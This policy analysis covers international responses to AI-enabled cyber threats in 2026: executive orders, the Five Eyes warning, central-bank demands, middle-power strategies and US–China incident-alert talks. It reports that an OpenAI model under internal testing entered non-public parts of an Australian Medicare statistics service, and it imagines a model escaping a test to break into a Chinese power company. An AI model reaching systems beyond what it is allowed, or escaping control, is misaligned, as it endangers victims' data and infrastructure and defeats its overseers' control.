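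The executive order is voluntary, so a developer can decline to take part. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), a comment by the London policy institute, mentions reports that technology companies had lobbied against an earlier version with a longer testing period. The order's most useful provision for people abroad may be the clearinghouse it tells the US Treasury to set up. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. Foreign users of the same software could install those patches too.

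The same government issued its compulsory order to Anthropic ten days after asking developers to cooperate voluntarily. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not quite optimal. A request is harder to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product. Such pressure can work quickly, but a foreign government cannot predict what will trigger it.

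### Where rules differ

The European and American rules have different deadlines, definitions and penalties, and most countries have no comparable rules at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes four problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination between countries. Harm can cross borders, and companies may move to wherever the rules are weakest (regulatory arbitrage). Some governments have far less capacity to supervise AI than others, and incompatible standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

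Competition between countries makes these problems worse, because a government may hesitate to require precautions that slow its own developers if it believes other governments will not require the same.

But coordination also has drawbacks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives them equal weight. Coordination limits what a country can decide for itself and makes rules harder to adapt to local conditions. Negotiations among governments with different priorities can drag on while the best models improve from month to month. Countries also lose the chance to learn from one another's experiments. In a few years, officials will be able to see whether New York's 72-hour reporting deadline or California's 15-day one produces more useful reports, whereas negotiators of an early treaty would have had to guess.

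Some differences matter much more than others. A developer that operates in both states can satisfy both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, so the mismatch causes it little trouble. A country that hosts a capable developer but has no rules is a bigger problem, because attackers can use whatever that developer releases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could fail, similarly argues that countries need to close the gaps that cross-border development and use create, but do not need identical regulation.

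### Warnings and orders

NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued it jointly on 22 June 2026, during the Anthropic dispute. CyberScoop reported that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite developers' efforts to restrict them.

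The forecast held up well, since anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. Governments with access to secret intelligence can give such a warning an authority that a company selling security products lacks.

The agencies then told organisations to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse their response to a breach. They admitted that none of this advice was new. They set no deadline, offered no money and promised nothing on behalf of their own governments. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented, but it did not give underfunded hospitals the means to replace their old machines.

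Financial supervisors went further because they have power over banks. On 7 July, the European Central Bank told important eurozone lenders to produce comprehensive plans by the end of October for dealing with AI-driven cyber risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray considered this the most prescriptive response yet by any major central bank. In the same week, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk to "severe". New York's financial regulator also sent letters to the companies it supervises. The letters imposed no new requirements, but the regulator's examiners tend to treat such letters as a guide to what they should find.

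The rating is a warning and the New York letters are guidance, but the ECB's letter demanded a plan by a set date from banks, the potential victims. Like faster patching, a good plan protects a bank whichever model an attacker uses, and it also benefits the bank's customers and trading partners abroad.

A bank's plan repairs nothing until the bank carries it out, so a supervisor has to go back and check. The approach also works only where a supervisor already exists. The EU's NIS 2 directive requires organisations in critical sectors, including many outside finance, to take proportionate security measures and give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Poorer countries often have neither such rules nor the inspectors to enforce them.

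### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments cannot in practice regulate a frontier developer, because none is based on their territory. The Chatham House comment, published on 3 June, discusses what such countries can do. It focuses on middle powers, states with some influence but no AI industry to match America's or China's. At that time, Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks. Most governments and central banks had no comparable access.

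Chatham House sees two options. Under alignment, a country offers one of the two leading powers, or its companies, benefits such as public data, energy or favourable treatment, and hopes for access and protection in return. Under coordination, middle powers act together. An existing network for sharing information about AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya, would also prepare for crises, support cross-border rapid response teams and bargain with AI companies as a bloc. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private emergency channels for diplomats.

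Chatham House warned that alignment with the United States would not guarantee countries access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days later, America's closest allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, along with everyone else.

The same event shows a weakness in the other option, which is for middle powers to bargain as a bloc. A bloc can offer AI companies the trust and stable market that, according to Chatham House, they want from it. But in June Anthropic wanted to serve its foreign customers and could not. Middle powers would therefore need promises from Washington as well as from the company, and they have much less bargaining power with Washington. The network they would build on also exists to exchange technical information, not to make political decisions, and nobody has yet agreed to change that.

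Woodward and Rogoyski therefore suggest combining several measures. Countries could negotiate guaranteed access in advance and keep open-weight models as a reserve. They could also run models on computers they control, share facilities with their neighbours, train specialists and keep improving ordinary security. Woodward and Rogoyski do not think most countries can build their own frontier models. The cost of training the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind them.

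The open-weight reserve is the only one of these measures that a country could use immediately and without anyone's permission, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. But the country would depend on a Chinese company for the next version.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Almost all frontier models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between them could bind the developers that matter most. Their progress in 2026 has mainly been agreeing to talk. Their last official meeting on AI had been in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

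Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

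A few days later the two presidents agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that the White House had not explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) found no commitment to slow development.

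By 17 November, neither government had announced a date for the meeting due that month, and nobody had said who would staff the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for reporting and responding to incidents, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

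A direct channel between governments would be worth having even if it only helped prevent retaliation for an accident. Suppose an American model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might retaliate before the developer had worked out what had happened. A prompt call could prevent that.

The talks are less promising as a way to control what companies release. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended in July that the governments limit themselves to a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and exclude export controls, policy on open models and access to American models. This is sensible advice for keeping two suspicious governments talking, but it excludes the release of capable open-weight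 models, which does more than almost anything else to undermine other developers' restraint.

A channel between two governments also leaves out other countries. EconoTimes mentions that in June 2026, during internal training and testing at OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Australia, as one of America's closest intelligence partners, would presumably hear of such an incident eventually, but a country without such close ties might not.

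### Governments as attackers

A more basic objection to relying on governments is that they are among the most capable attackers. The WannaCry worm of 2017, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, used the same leaked NSA exploit as NotPetya. Microsoft supplied the patch. The worm disrupted hospitals across England until, as Chatham House recalls, a young researcher found a way to switch it off.

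Five of the six officials who signed the Five Eyes warning work in intelligence agencies that also break into foreign networks, or in centres that belong to such agencies. The exception is the head of CISA. The US government had early access to Mythos Preview, and outsiders cannot tell whether its agencies used the model only to repair software.

The US government has a formal process, whose charter it published in 2017, for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for its own use. AI affects this decision because it can help others find the same flaw. Suppose somebody else has a 10% chance of discovering a given flaw each month. The chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.9^12, or about 28%. If better models raise the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance that the flaw stays secret for a year falls to about 7%. A flaw that an agency keeps is then more likely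 to be used in an attack on its own country's hospitals within the year. Agencies that reason this way should disclose more flaws, and sooner, though some may instead use theirs quickly.

The objection is a good reason not to give any single agency every report and every key. It is weaker evidence that companies can manage alone, because the attackers it describes are states, and a developer cannot deter a state or negotiate with it. A practical answer is to keep the work of fixing flaws separate from espionage. The American clearinghouse has one advantage here, since the Treasury is not a spy agency. Foreign companies' trust in it will depend on whether it promises not to pass unpatched flaws to spy agencies, and whether anyone independent can check that it keeps the promise.

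### Work that companies and states could share

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists evaluation, technical standards, incident reporting and information exchange as tasks that countries can share. Their value depends on who takes part, whether participants do what they agreed to do, and whether the arrangement covers the companies and activities that cause the danger. Each task also requires contributions from both companies and states.

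Of the things governments could supply, testing is the furthest along, as UK AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed. To show that such tests protect anyone, researchers would look for releases that a developer delayed or changed because of a result, and check whether attacks in the following months used the abilities the testers had measured. A country without a testing institute could use the published results for free.

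Incident reporting needs a developer that detects a break-in and someone who can reach the victim. Anthropic had trouble reaching one victim in July, but a national cybersecurity agency may already know whom to call at a hospital or power company in its country. If developers could send warnings through such agencies, the main measure of success would be how many hours pass between a developer's discovery and someone at the victim organization reading the warning, measured separately for victims at home and abroad. Officials could measure this in an unannounced exercise and test the channel between Washington and Beijing the same way.

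AI developers can find flaws and draft patches, and governments can pay maintainers and require owners of essential systems to install the patches. Researchers can scan the public internet for outdated versions of many programs, so they could compare how many vulnerable systems remain in each country 30 days after a patch is issued. Counting patches alone would not show whether they had been installed. If the clearinghouse speeds up repairs in the United States but not in Kenya, it is not yet helping people across borders. Scans miss equipment inside private networks, which only its owners or an inspector can count.

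Users of defensive models need promises of continued access from both the developer and the government that can overrule it. A written guarantee might let hospitals, utilities and emergency security firms in allied and poorer countries keep using a model for 90 days after Washington restricts it, unless officials show that a particular user is a danger. Nobody will know whether such a guarantee works until the next order like the one of 12 June.
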